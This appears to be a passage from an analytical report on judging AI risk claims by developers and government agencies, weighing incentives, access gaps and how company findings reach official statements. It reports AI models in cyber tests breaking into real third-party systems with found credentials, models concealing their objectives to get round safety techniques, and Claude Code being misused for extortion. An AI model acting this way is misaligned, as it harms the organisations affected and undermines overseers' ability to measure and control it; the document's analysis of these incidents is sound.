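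Officials often lack the newest models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part. A month later, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports that Britain's AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models.

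They are also short of specialists. The executive order gives a role in the testing scheme to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends American civilian networks. Starks (2026) reported in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* that around 1,000 people had left CISA by September 2026. The agency was trying to rebuild, but roughly 250 prospective recruits were still waiting for clearance, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*. Presumably few of those who left were experts on frontier models, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the loss of AI expertise. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) called for the government to start rebuilding that expertise immediately.

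Governments can borrow expertise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and technical staff and don't depend on developers for money. Agencies can also use tests written by companies. In October 2026, Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, published a test of chemical risks to help government agencies judge models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). An agency that used it would be making its own measurement, but any mistakes in the company's questions would affect the results.

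### What "all-source" means

All-source intelligence analysts combine different kinds of evidence, such as intercepted messages and satellite images, while some of their colleagues specialise in one kind. In January 2024, the NCSC wrote that its assessment team fuses "all-source information". The team drew on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources, the same inputs that its later assessments list.

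Industry can contribute to all four sources on the list, not only "industry knowledge". Open sources include developers' system cards and threat reports, and developers' employees write some of the academic papers on AI. Classified intelligence may also begin with a company's claim, for example if an agency intercepts a foreign official's message about a system card. The NCSC also works with industry partners "for expert input into our assessments", so company staff may help interpret the evidence as well as supply it.

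So one developer's announcement could reach an analyst in four forms. A good analyst would notice, but the phrase "all-source" doesn't guarantee it. It describes the sources the team may use, and a particular judgement may rest on only one of the four. The NCSC also calls its judgements "independent", which refers to who reached the conclusion and doesn't specify where the evidence came from.

All-source analysis is still valuable because analysts can check one kind of evidence against another. If a developer's logs showed misuse falling while victims reported more AI-assisted attacks, an analyst who saw both would suspect that criminals had moved to other models. Neither the developer nor the victims could easily work that out from their own evidence.

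Readers can gauge what evidence might lie behind an NCSC judgement by asking who could have known it. In May 2025, the NCSC judged that, in the near term, only highly capable states could use the full potential of AI in advanced cyber operations. To know this, an analyst would need some idea of what foreign states were building, which is a natural subject for classified intelligence. The same document says that the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days. Security companies track this interval, so that claim could have come entirely from industry.

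### Models that stay inside companies

In July 2026, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argued in *Under the Radar* that American testing misses the best models. It calls these "undisclosed models", which a company has finished training but only its own staff can use. While companies spend weeks teaching a new model to refuse harmful requests and making it cheaper to run, their employees already use it, often to build the next one.

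The institute found gaps in two policies. The executive order asks developers for access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners", so the government may never get access to a model that the company doesn't plan to release. If the company's staff use a model for two months before the partners get it, the government could get access a month after the staff do, even if everyone cooperates. The second policy was a set of export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on 12 June on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after learning that users could bypass their safeguards. The controls named only those models, so they didn't apply to a successor that, according to reports the institute cites, Anthropic finished training later that month.

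The basic argument is sound, since officials can't test a model they don't know about, but the size of the gap is less clear. The institute puts undisclosed models about two months ahead of the public frontier as of early 2026, but gives no source for the figure. Its main example of a delay is o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released four months later. Officials would have known about o3 from the announcement, even though they lacked access to it for most of those four months.

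The executive order may also reach further than the 30-day rule suggests, because it tells agencies to let developers ask whether "model(s) under development" fall under the scheme. The institute acknowledges this but says it isn't clear whether or when officials would get to test such models. The detailed rules might settle the question, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published the framework it finalised in August. The administration later declined to hand over key documents about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

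Government testers see some models early. CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by the time it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and The Decoder reports that some were of unreleased models. The agreements provide for tests before deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But a model that a company submits shortly before release may be older than the one its researchers are using. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define the covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short.

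The America First Policy Institute offers three remedies. Agencies could interpret the voluntary scheme to include internal models, the President could require companies to hand them over, or companies could report regularly on what their best internal models can do. The first two would let officials run independent tests, though each new internal model would take up the time of scarce specialists. Reports would require fewer resources, but an official statement that relied on them would only repeat or, at best, endorse what the companies said. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It might also help, but auditing a company's controls doesn't replace testing its model.

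Companies may have better models than the ones officials have seen, and this weakens reassuring official claims more than alarming ones. If officials have watched a model break into a simulated network, that finding holds even if a company has a better model. But officials who say that no model can yet do this have evidence only about the models they have seen.

### The Pentagon pays developers to forecast risks

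Officials learn some of what they know about future models from developers under contract. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototype AI tools for the armed forces. A news organisation sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes their contents.

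Under the contracts, the companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which means predicting the dangers of coming models and imagining how someone might exploit them. The stated aim was to help the department "avoid strategic surprise". The companies also agreed to brief officials on how well their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. Google was to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI, though one might expect the Pentagon to know more about that than Google does.

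The Intercept found that the Pentagon could also give the companies test datasets and briefings on military missions and threats. So if a developer and the Pentagon publish similar warnings about foreign attackers, either may have learned of the threat from the other, regardless of which published first.

Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that the arrangement was "a very concerning development". Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She said that the companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and had favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race or human extinction. She also questioned the companies' fitness for the work, because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests. She argued that a company reporting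 on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest, and that independent assessment would serve the public better.

Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment. OpenAI, which The Intercept is suing over copyright, did not address risk forecasting in its reply. It said that its tools support legitimate national security work and that its agreement forbids uses such as mass domestic surveillance.

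Khlaaf is right about the conflict of interest, but nobody outside a company can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Its developers know what they plan to train, how much computing power they will use and what their early experiments show. It would be odd for a defence department not to ask them. The danger is that the department then presents their forecasts as its own. It could guard against this by recording each forecast, checking it once the model exists and naming the developer as the source whenever a forecast appears in an official assessment.

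The contracts show what the companies agreed to provide, but we don't know which forecasts they delivered or whether any published assessment used any of them. The supply may also have been interrupted in March 2026, when the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and banned its services from government use. A federal judge overturned the decision in August.

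### Who is better placed to know

The evidence each side has that the other lacks depends on the danger, and on whether the claim is about what a model can do or how people are using it.

| Subject | What models can do | What people do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Developers for the newest models, governments for tests on their own networks | Governments |
| Biological weapons | Each has part of the answer | Governments |
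| Nuclear weapons | Governments, if they have the model | Governments |
| Automated AI research | Developers | Developers |

AI developers are usually the first to know that a new model has a hacking ability its predecessors lacked. But the NSA and GCHQ employ expert hackers and know which defences stop real attacks, so they may be better judges of how much the new ability matters. They also know more about actual attacks, although a developer may know more about those that used its own service.

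In biology, developers can hire scientists to write questions and mark the answers, and much of the relevant research is public. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave an example in *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), his written answers to a congressional committee. R1-0528, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, refused to answer only 4 of Anthropic's 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two of Anthropic's own models refused 13 and 12. The test measures willingness to answer, and a willing model may still give useless advice. Anthropic concluded that DeepSeek's R1 models did not create materially new national security risks.

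Governments have secret records of where past weapons programmes got stuck, which can help assessors judge whether an AI model's answer would help someone make a weapon. Clark conceded that Anthropic's "national security expertise is limited relative to the federal government". He asked Congress to fund a team with both security and AI expertise, and wanted the government to assess models with the same evaluation frameworks that companies use. A shared framework would make results easier to compare, but any flaw in it would mislead both sides in the same way.

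Governments have their clearest advantage in nuclear weapons. American law makes most information about their design secret, so a developer's staff can't lawfully consult it without clearance, and they may not be able to tell whether a model's detailed, confident answer is right. Government specialists can, if they have the model and a secure place to run it, because even the questions might reveal secrets. Clark asked for more classified computing for this work, and CAISI's newer agreements allow tests in classified settings. An official finding on nuclear risk can therefore add far more to a developer's claim than one on a subject where the developer can check the answers itself.

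Developers, by contrast, have better evidence about automated AI research, in which models do the work of building better models, because it takes place inside their companies, often with models that nobody else has. According to the America First Policy Institute, Anthropic reported that its staff each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as the average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of it. An agency could test a model on research tasks, but it would need the company's internal records to know how much faster the research was going. Even those records must be interpreted carefully, since engineers can write eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress. Unless an agency has obtained such records or run its own tests, its statements about the pace of automated research probably repeat what developers have told it.

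## What does each side gain from a high or a low estimate?

People who know an AI model well may still have reasons to make it sound more or less dangerous than it is. In the worked example, the reader gave the developer a 0.3 chance of announcing a hacking ability that its model lacked, partly because the developer's staff might want publicity. The right number depends on what the developer would gain from a false announcement and what it would lose if someone exposed it. Agencies also have less familiar motives of their own.

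### What developers want people to believe

Developers nearly always gain when people think their models are capable, because customers pay for ability and investors pay for expected profits. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, a week before it confidentially submitted draft IPO paperwork to regulators, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). In the version it published in October, the company told investors that its success depends in large part on building the best frontier models, as Mills reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026).

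A reputation for danger is a less reliable asset. Armed forces, for example, want powerful models with few restrictions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in September 2026 that the military needs to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). He said the department had by then moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic because of their dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic won in court in August, but a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the company's designation as a "supply chain risk" in September, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The company has asked the full court to rehear the case.

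Companies also have reasons to play danger down. Bad test results can delay a launch, and evidence of harm can end up in court. Within about two weeks in the autumn of 2026, a public interest law group sued OpenAI because models the company was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about its chatbot's safety. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

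Regulation can give developers a reason to prefer either high or low estimates of AI capability. Suppose a new law required safety tests costing $20 million a year. A start-up that had raised $30 million might have to close, but Anthropic would hardly notice. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A large developer could therefore profit from public fear that led to such a law. But rules aimed at the newest models hurt the largest developers most. The export controls of June 2026, for example, cut off every foreign national from Anthropic's two best models for more than two weeks.

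### When a company warns about its own product

American courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception for some that would have badly damaged the speaker's own interests. The reasoning is that a sensible person would say such a thing only if they believed it.

Suppose the developer's 0.3 chance of a false announcement consists of 0.1 for honest mistakes and 0.2 for publicity-seeking. If an announcement would bring lawsuits and a delayed launch instead of publicity, the 0.2 disappears. The developer would also be less willing to announce a true finding, so the reader might lower that probability from 0.9 to 0.5. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5/0.1, or 5, and the announcement raises the reader's belief from 20% to 56%, compared with 43% before. The gain is moderate because the developer could still be honestly mistaken about its own product. Silence would be weak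 evidence of safety, because this developer would keep quiet about half the real dangers.

It is often hard to tell whether a warning about an AI model goes against the company's interest. A carmaker that admits its brakes fail gains nothing from it. But a company that says its model is too good at hacking to release is also telling customers that the model is good at programming.

One way to handle this is to separate claims about power from admissions of lost control. In its October filing, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cyber security tests. According to Mills, one model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals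 beyond their assigned tasks. The company also told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. These disclosures seem unlikely to attract cautious business customers, so they deserve more weight than a boast about how many software flaws the models can find.

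Actions that cost a company money can be better evidence than words. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did poorly in safety tests. A company would not normally give up revenue from its newest model to seem dangerous. But OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny for the Hugging Face break-in at the time, and releasing a model with bad results might have hurt it more than halting the release.

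### Is danger a form of marketing?

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, is the most powerful critic to accuse AI companies of spreading fear for profit. According to Walker, he said in 2026 that they were trying to panic Americans into pressing for a regulatory "moat" that would stop smaller competitors from catching up. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he also doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits to AI development.

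In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (2026), the journalist Ken Klippenstein makes the charge more broadly, arguing that technologists profit from the attention their warnings attract and that calling AI a national security matter puts it beyond the public's reach. He reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, made similar accusations in 2023. He adds that both have interests of their own, because they advocate models that anyone can download and strict licensing would hurt the companies that build such models.

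A more specific complaint came from someone who had used Anthropic's Mythos model. In April 2026, the company said Mythos was too dangerous for general release and gave outside security experts early access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. One participant told the Washington Examiner, in *Security expert* (2026), that "some of the public statements were exaggerated" and that Mythos was just better at coding tasks than earlier models. He denied that it could hack into critical systems on a single command. The newspaper did not name him or his employer, so readers can't tell whether he worked for one of the Anthropic rivals that took part in the project.

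Anthropic rejected the criticism, saying the delay gave organisations time to patch their software. It said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 of the most serious vulnerabilities in important software. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 issues in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

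The Mozilla result is the strongest part of this reply, because Mozilla's engineers had to spend time fixing the flaws and had little reason to do so for Anthropic's benefit. But it doesn't refute the anonymous participant, because a model could find hundreds of flaws in a browser without being able to break into a power station by itself.

Anthropic's record on legislation is also mixed. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, notes that the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed the far weaker SB 53. "Opposed" is incomplete, because after legislators amended SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company that wanted regulation to burden its rivals might have been expected to prefer the stricter bill, but it might also prefer a mild law that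 it already obeyed.

Warning about AI has also hurt Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors in October its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It had already lost most of its Pentagon work by insisting on safeguards. Raising fear may still benefit the company overall, but these are large harms for a publicity campaign to bring on the company running it.

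Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and takes the risk of human extinction seriously, thinks instead that Anthropic's filing plays the danger down "quite a lot" so that the company will sound as normal as possible to investors. Critics can read the same document as alarmist or complacent because they start from different views of the danger. A true warning can also be excellent marketing, so showing that a company profits from fear does not settle whether the fear is justified. But it should make readers think the company more likely to give the same warning even if it were false.

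### What false claims cost

Anthropic's filing is an S-1, the form an American company must submit before it first sells shares to the public. Once an S-1 takes effect, buyers can sue over a false statement of an important fact, or over an omission that made the rest misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares may also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care.

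This gives companies a strong reason not to exaggerate what their products can do or hide known problems. They have much less reason to avoid excessive warnings, since shareholders who lose money rarely complain that the company warned them too much. Lawyers therefore tend to list every risk they can think of. The risk section takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). At 69,800 words, it is more than four times as long as Meta's was, but the risk section from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, was also long, at 50,400 words.

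The filing's most quoted phrase, that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", is weak evidence, because Anthropic's lawyers would probably have included it even if they thought the chance was tiny. The account of the four models that broke into real systems is much stronger evidence. It describes events, and American courts have allowed investors to sue companies for presenting a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened.

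Filing a document with a government agency doesn't make it an official assessment either. Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the contents. The form is also written for investors, so it doesn't fully describe the dangers to everyone else, as Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*.

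The FTC, which can punish companies for deceiving consumers, began an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On 14 October, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). On the day Anthropic published its filing, the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). It sent such demands to people at other AI companies too. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

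Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that under American law, a claim or omission is deceptive if it matters to consumers and is likely to mislead a reasonable one. A company could easily fall under this rule if it called its chatbot safe while concealing serious incidents, or advertised abilities its product lacked. An exaggerated warning to Congress would be much harder to punish, since few consumers buy a chatbot because of it and American law broadly protects lobbying. The inquiry should therefore make developers more careful not to understate danger to customers, but it may do little to stop the panic-mongering Ferguson complains of. Demands for documents prove nothing by themselves, and Ferguson had publicly questioned the companies' motives before he had their answers.

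### Missed threats and false alarms

An agency can fail by missing a real threat or by warning of one that doesn't exist, and the first mistake usually does more harm. Suppose a missed threat does ten units of harm and a false alarm does one, by leading organisations to waste money on defences they don't need. If p is the chance that the threat is real, the expected harm is 10 × p from staying silent and 1 × (1 − p) from warning. The agency should therefore warn whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. An honest agency that follows this rule will issue many warnings about threats that are probably not real.

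This changes what a reader can learn from a warning. For example, the agency's own investigation might find strong evidence, ambiguous evidence or nothing, with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% if the threat is real and 5%, 45% and 50% if it isn't. If everyone starts with a 20% belief in the threat, ambiguous evidence lowers this to 18%. That is still high enough for an agency to issue a warning if it considers a missed threat much worse than a false alarm. An agency that considered the two mistakes equally bad would warn only on strong evidence.

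| | Agency that fears missing a threat | Agency that fears both mistakes equally |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a warning | 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 | 0.5/0.05 = 10 |
| Reader's belief after a warning | 31% | 71% |
| Likelihood ratio of silence | 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 | 0.5/0.95 = 0.53 |
| Reader's belief after silence | 5% | 12% |

A warning deserves less weight when it comes from an easily alarmed agency. If such an agency has examined the model and still sees no cause for alarm, that is good news, but readers learn nothing from its silence if it never examined the model.

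Officials may be quicker to warn than the public would want. After a missed attack, an inquiry may end their careers, while other people pay for the unnecessary patches after a false alarm. If officials count a missed threat as 50 times worse than a false alarm, they will warn even when the chance of an attack is only 2%. But false alarms also do harm later, as Richard Betts discussed in "Analysis, War, and Decision" (1978), an article on why intelligence failures are inevitable. If agencies always assume the worst, they waste money and people stop listening. Israel mobilised at great expense in the spring of 1973 for an Egyptian attack that didn't come, then hesitated in October before Egypt attacked.

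None of this should affect the probability that analysts report. If they think a threat has an 18% chance of being real, they can write "highly unlikely" and still advise people to prepare. The estimate becomes misleading if they write "likely" instead because they want people to prepare.

### Budgets, politics and China

Political scientists call exaggerated official warnings "threat inflation". In *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), A. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer define it as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. By this definition, a warning that turns out to be wrong isn't inflated if the evidence supported it at the time. The definition is hard to apply to AI because most people who can judge a frontier model work for its developer, a competitor or a government with plans for the technology.

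An agency that wants a larger budget has an obvious motive to overstate a threat. In the late 1950s, intelligence officers in the US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, predicted far more Soviet missiles than their Army and Navy colleagues did. Satellite photographs later showed that the Air Force had been badly wrong. An institute that tests AI for dangers can likewise justify its budget more easily if it finds some, though it may also need to stay on good terms with developers to get access to their models. In *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, Kozlowskyj (2026) expected the American agencies' pages on AI to put pressure on the government to review its cuts to research spending. That effect is plausible, but it doesn't show that the analysts wrote the pages for that purpose.

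Political leaders can press for low estimates as well as high ones. Joshua Rovner argued in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that leaders are most likely to pressure intelligence agencies after publicly committing to a policy that faces strong opposition at home. In 1967, when the Johnson administration wanted to show progress in Vietnam, the CIA accepted a count of enemy forces that left out irregular militia, although its own analysts had argued for a much higher figure. Two years later, when the Nixon administration wanted support for a missile defence system, the CIA's director removed an estimate's statement that the Soviet Union was unlikely to be seeking the ability to strike first.

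Scholars disagree about how much political pressure explains the mistakes over Iraq. Rovner believed that it made the agencies sound much more certain in 2002 than they had before. Robert Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), thought politics was a minor cause. He noted that analysts had resisted pressure to say Saddam Hussein was working with al-Qaeda, and that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed he had forbidden weapons. The WMD Commission found no evidence that analysts had changed their judgements under political pressure, though it thought the atmosphere had discouraged scepticism.

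Political pressure was visible at the March 2026 hearing on the annual threat assessment. Tulsi Gabbard wrote in her testimony that Iran had made "no efforts" to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium since American bombing the previous summer. In person, she said that Iran was "trying to recover" from the damage, according to Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026). The written statement undercut one of the administration's reasons for the war it had begun that February. Gabbard said she had skipped some passages because time was running long. The written testimony kept the analysts' conclusion, so the case shows that an official's spoken summary can stray from the intelligence, but it is weaker evidence that anyone changed the intelligence itself.

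By Rovner's reasoning, AI is a likely subject for such pressure, because the Trump administration has promised to win a race in a technology that many Americans fear. Officials who promote AI have reason to play down its dangers. In September 2026, Michael, who leads the Pentagon's effort to adopt AI faster, dismissed fears of mass unemployment and human destruction as a "doom loop". He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer whose warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" had drawn more than 150 million views. CAISI, the American testing centre, is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American companies.

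Rivalry with China encourages officials to say both that AI is enormously powerful and that slowing down would be unwise. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, for example, used the threat assessment's statements about China to ask whether Washington was acting urgently enough. The rivalry can also affect how officials judge Chinese models. But the administration doesn't always try to reassure people. It imposed the June export controls on an American company, and by October its officials were investigating the industry.

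### Have the agencies been calmer than the companies?

Klippenstein thinks American intelligence agencies give the most reasonable account of AI's dangers, although he considers them "far from immune to threat inflation". He found only three passages about these dangers in the 2026 threat assessment, including the remarks on human control and autonomy, and none about human extinction or superintelligence. He concludes that the agencies see AI as magnifying existing threats. He finds the same view at the Department of Homeland Security, which wrote that AI was "adding layers of complexity" to threats such as cyber attacks, disinformation and the spread of knowledge about chemical and biological weapons.

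He is right about the difference in tone. In September 2026, according to Ortutay, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet. Two months later, Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but said the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker didn't already have. The two statements don't contradict each other, because Amodei was predicting what AI would soon be able to do and the NCSC was describing what criminals had done. But the NCSC could just as easily have frightened people, and it chose to reassure them on that point.

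Klippenstein's other evidence is weaker. An annual survey that mainly covers the following year and has about a page on AI is a poor source for views on human extinction, and it may omit the subject because nobody asked about it. The Homeland Security document dates from September 2024, before most of the models that caused the alarm. He also relies on the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with Pentagon funding, which described AI as adding "entropy and chaos" to problems people already face. RAND's researchers are informed outsiders, but their report doesn't show what the intelligence agencies think.

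Agencies have sometimes raised alarms too. Defense One called AI "a major subtheme" of the same threat assessment. In June, the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued what Democracy Now!'s *"Five Eyes" Intelligence Alliance Warns AI Models Pose Huge Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) called a rare joint statement about powerful new models. The agencies have been calmer than the companies about extinction and about what attackers have already done, but their views on what hackers may do next are closer to the companies' views.

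### When two biased parties agree

Independent sources need not be disinterested. Two sources have independent errors if a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. A source is disinterested if it gains nothing from either a high or a low estimate. A developer and an agency could investigate a model separately, with different tests, and both gain from alarming the public. Two institutes with no stake in the answer could still make the same mistake because they share a flawed set of tasks.

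When both parties have a stake in the answer, their agreement is stronger evidence if their interests are opposed, because one of them must be speaking against its interest whichever answer they give. Suppose a developer that likes publicity announces a dangerous ability, and an agency that also gains from alarm investigates separately and agrees. If each has the usual likelihood ratio of 3, the reader ends at 69%, as before. If the agency would instead rather reassure people, it might confirm a real danger 50% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. Its likelihood ratio would then be 10, and its agreement would take the reader to 88%.

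The Pentagon and Anthropic, for example, have fought in court, and the Pentagon's technology chief ridicules the fears Anthropic's staff express. If the Pentagon tested an Anthropic model and confirmed one of the company's warnings, the finding would deserve a lot of weight.

Sides with opposed motives can still make the same error if they rely on the same evidence. Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq, so its intelligence service had no political reason to exaggerate Iraq's weapons. Yet Washington received Curveball's false story through that service's reports.

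## How do company claims get into official statements?

When officials take a claim from an AI company, they usually shorten it. They may drop the company's name, the numbers and the words that showed how sure the company was, until the claim looks like the government's own finding. For several statements from 2025 and 2026, the company's original is public, so anyone can compare the two.

### An extortion case reaches the Senate

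In late August 2025, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in a campaign of breaking into networks, stealing data and threatening to publish it. Claude scanned thousands of the gateways that staff use to connect to an employer's network and identified the weak ones. It then helped collect passwords, used stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes asking for $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic said the campaign had potentially affected at least 17 organisations in the previous month, "across government, healthcare, emergency services, and religious institutions".

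Almost seven months later, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, gave the Senate Intelligence Committee a very similar list in her one concrete example of an AI-assisted attack. The example is in her prepared remarks, included in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), and she changed only a few words of it when she spoke (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). Defense One then reported her remarks.

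| Detail | Anthropic, August 2025 | Gabbard, March 2026 | Defense One, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One cybercriminal | "Cyber actors" | China |
| Tool | Claude Code | "An AI tool" | "An AI tool" |
| Victims | At least 17 organisations, "potentially" | No number | No number |
| Sectors | Government, healthcare, emergency services, religious institutions | The same four in the same order, plus "public health" | As Gabbard |
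| Date | The month before the report | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Source | Anthropic's own investigation | None | Gabbard |

Gabbard left out the company, the product and the number of victims, and referred to one criminal as "actors". She also dropped the company's word "potentially", which was a sensible caution because the company could see only part of what had happened.

The phrase "public health" is probably not new information. The American government divides critical infrastructure into 16 official sectors, including "Healthcare and Public Health" and "Emergency Services", and someone may have reworded Anthropic's list to match. Gabbard's remarks kept religious institutions, which are not one of the 16. Defence contractors and financial services are both on the official list, and Anthropic wrote a few pages later that the criminal had robbed one of each, but Gabbard mentioned neither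 victim. The defence contractor lost export-controlled documents, which an intelligence chief would be expected to care about more than a church's donor records. These omissions are what we would expect if whoever wrote her remarks had worked from Anthropic's summary or from press coverage of it. The Japan Times (2025), for example, gave the same four sectors in the same order.

The order of the list is also evidence of copying. There are 360 ways to choose and order four of those six kinds of victim, but people don't choose at random, and many would start with government. Suppose, then, that an author with separate evidence had a one in 20 chance of producing Anthropic's list. If an author who copied would keep the list half the time, the match multiplies the odds of copying by ten. Anthropic itself didn't always use this order. In a statement that The Hacker News quoted, it put healthcare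 first and government third.

The date is a weaker clue. The Hacker News placed the operation in July 2025, and Anthropic later wrote that it had identified the operation in June. The report came out in August, so a speechwriter who took the date from its cover would have written August. But Gizmodo reported that the operation lasted more than three months, so part of it could have fallen in August.

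This evidence makes it likely that Gabbard's example came from Anthropic, but it doesn't rule out that the agencies had other sources. Several victims were public bodies, which may have called the FBI, and Anthropic had passed technical details of the attack to unnamed "key partners". The agencies may also have checked the story thoroughly before Gabbard told it, but the public record doesn't show that they did, and she gave no fact about the operation that Anthropic hadn't already published. Her example should therefore add very little for a reader who knows Anthropic's report. A reader who doesn't connect the two might overrate her example, or even count the same criminal twice in a list of AI-assisted attacks, as an Anthropic case from July and an intelligence case from August.

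Defense One's article added its own mistake by calling the operation "China-run". Gabbard didn't say this in either version. She had named China as a persistent cyber threat shortly before, which may explain the confusion, and Anthropic had by then blamed China for a different campaign. The little evidence about the extortionist points away from China. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the criminal's instructions, Claude is asked to reply in Russian, and Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, spoke only of an individual hacker outside the United States. If a later speech or report calls this operation Chinese, then by the shared-error rule its author probably relied on the Defense One article or something that drew on it.

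### The espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic made a bigger claim in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

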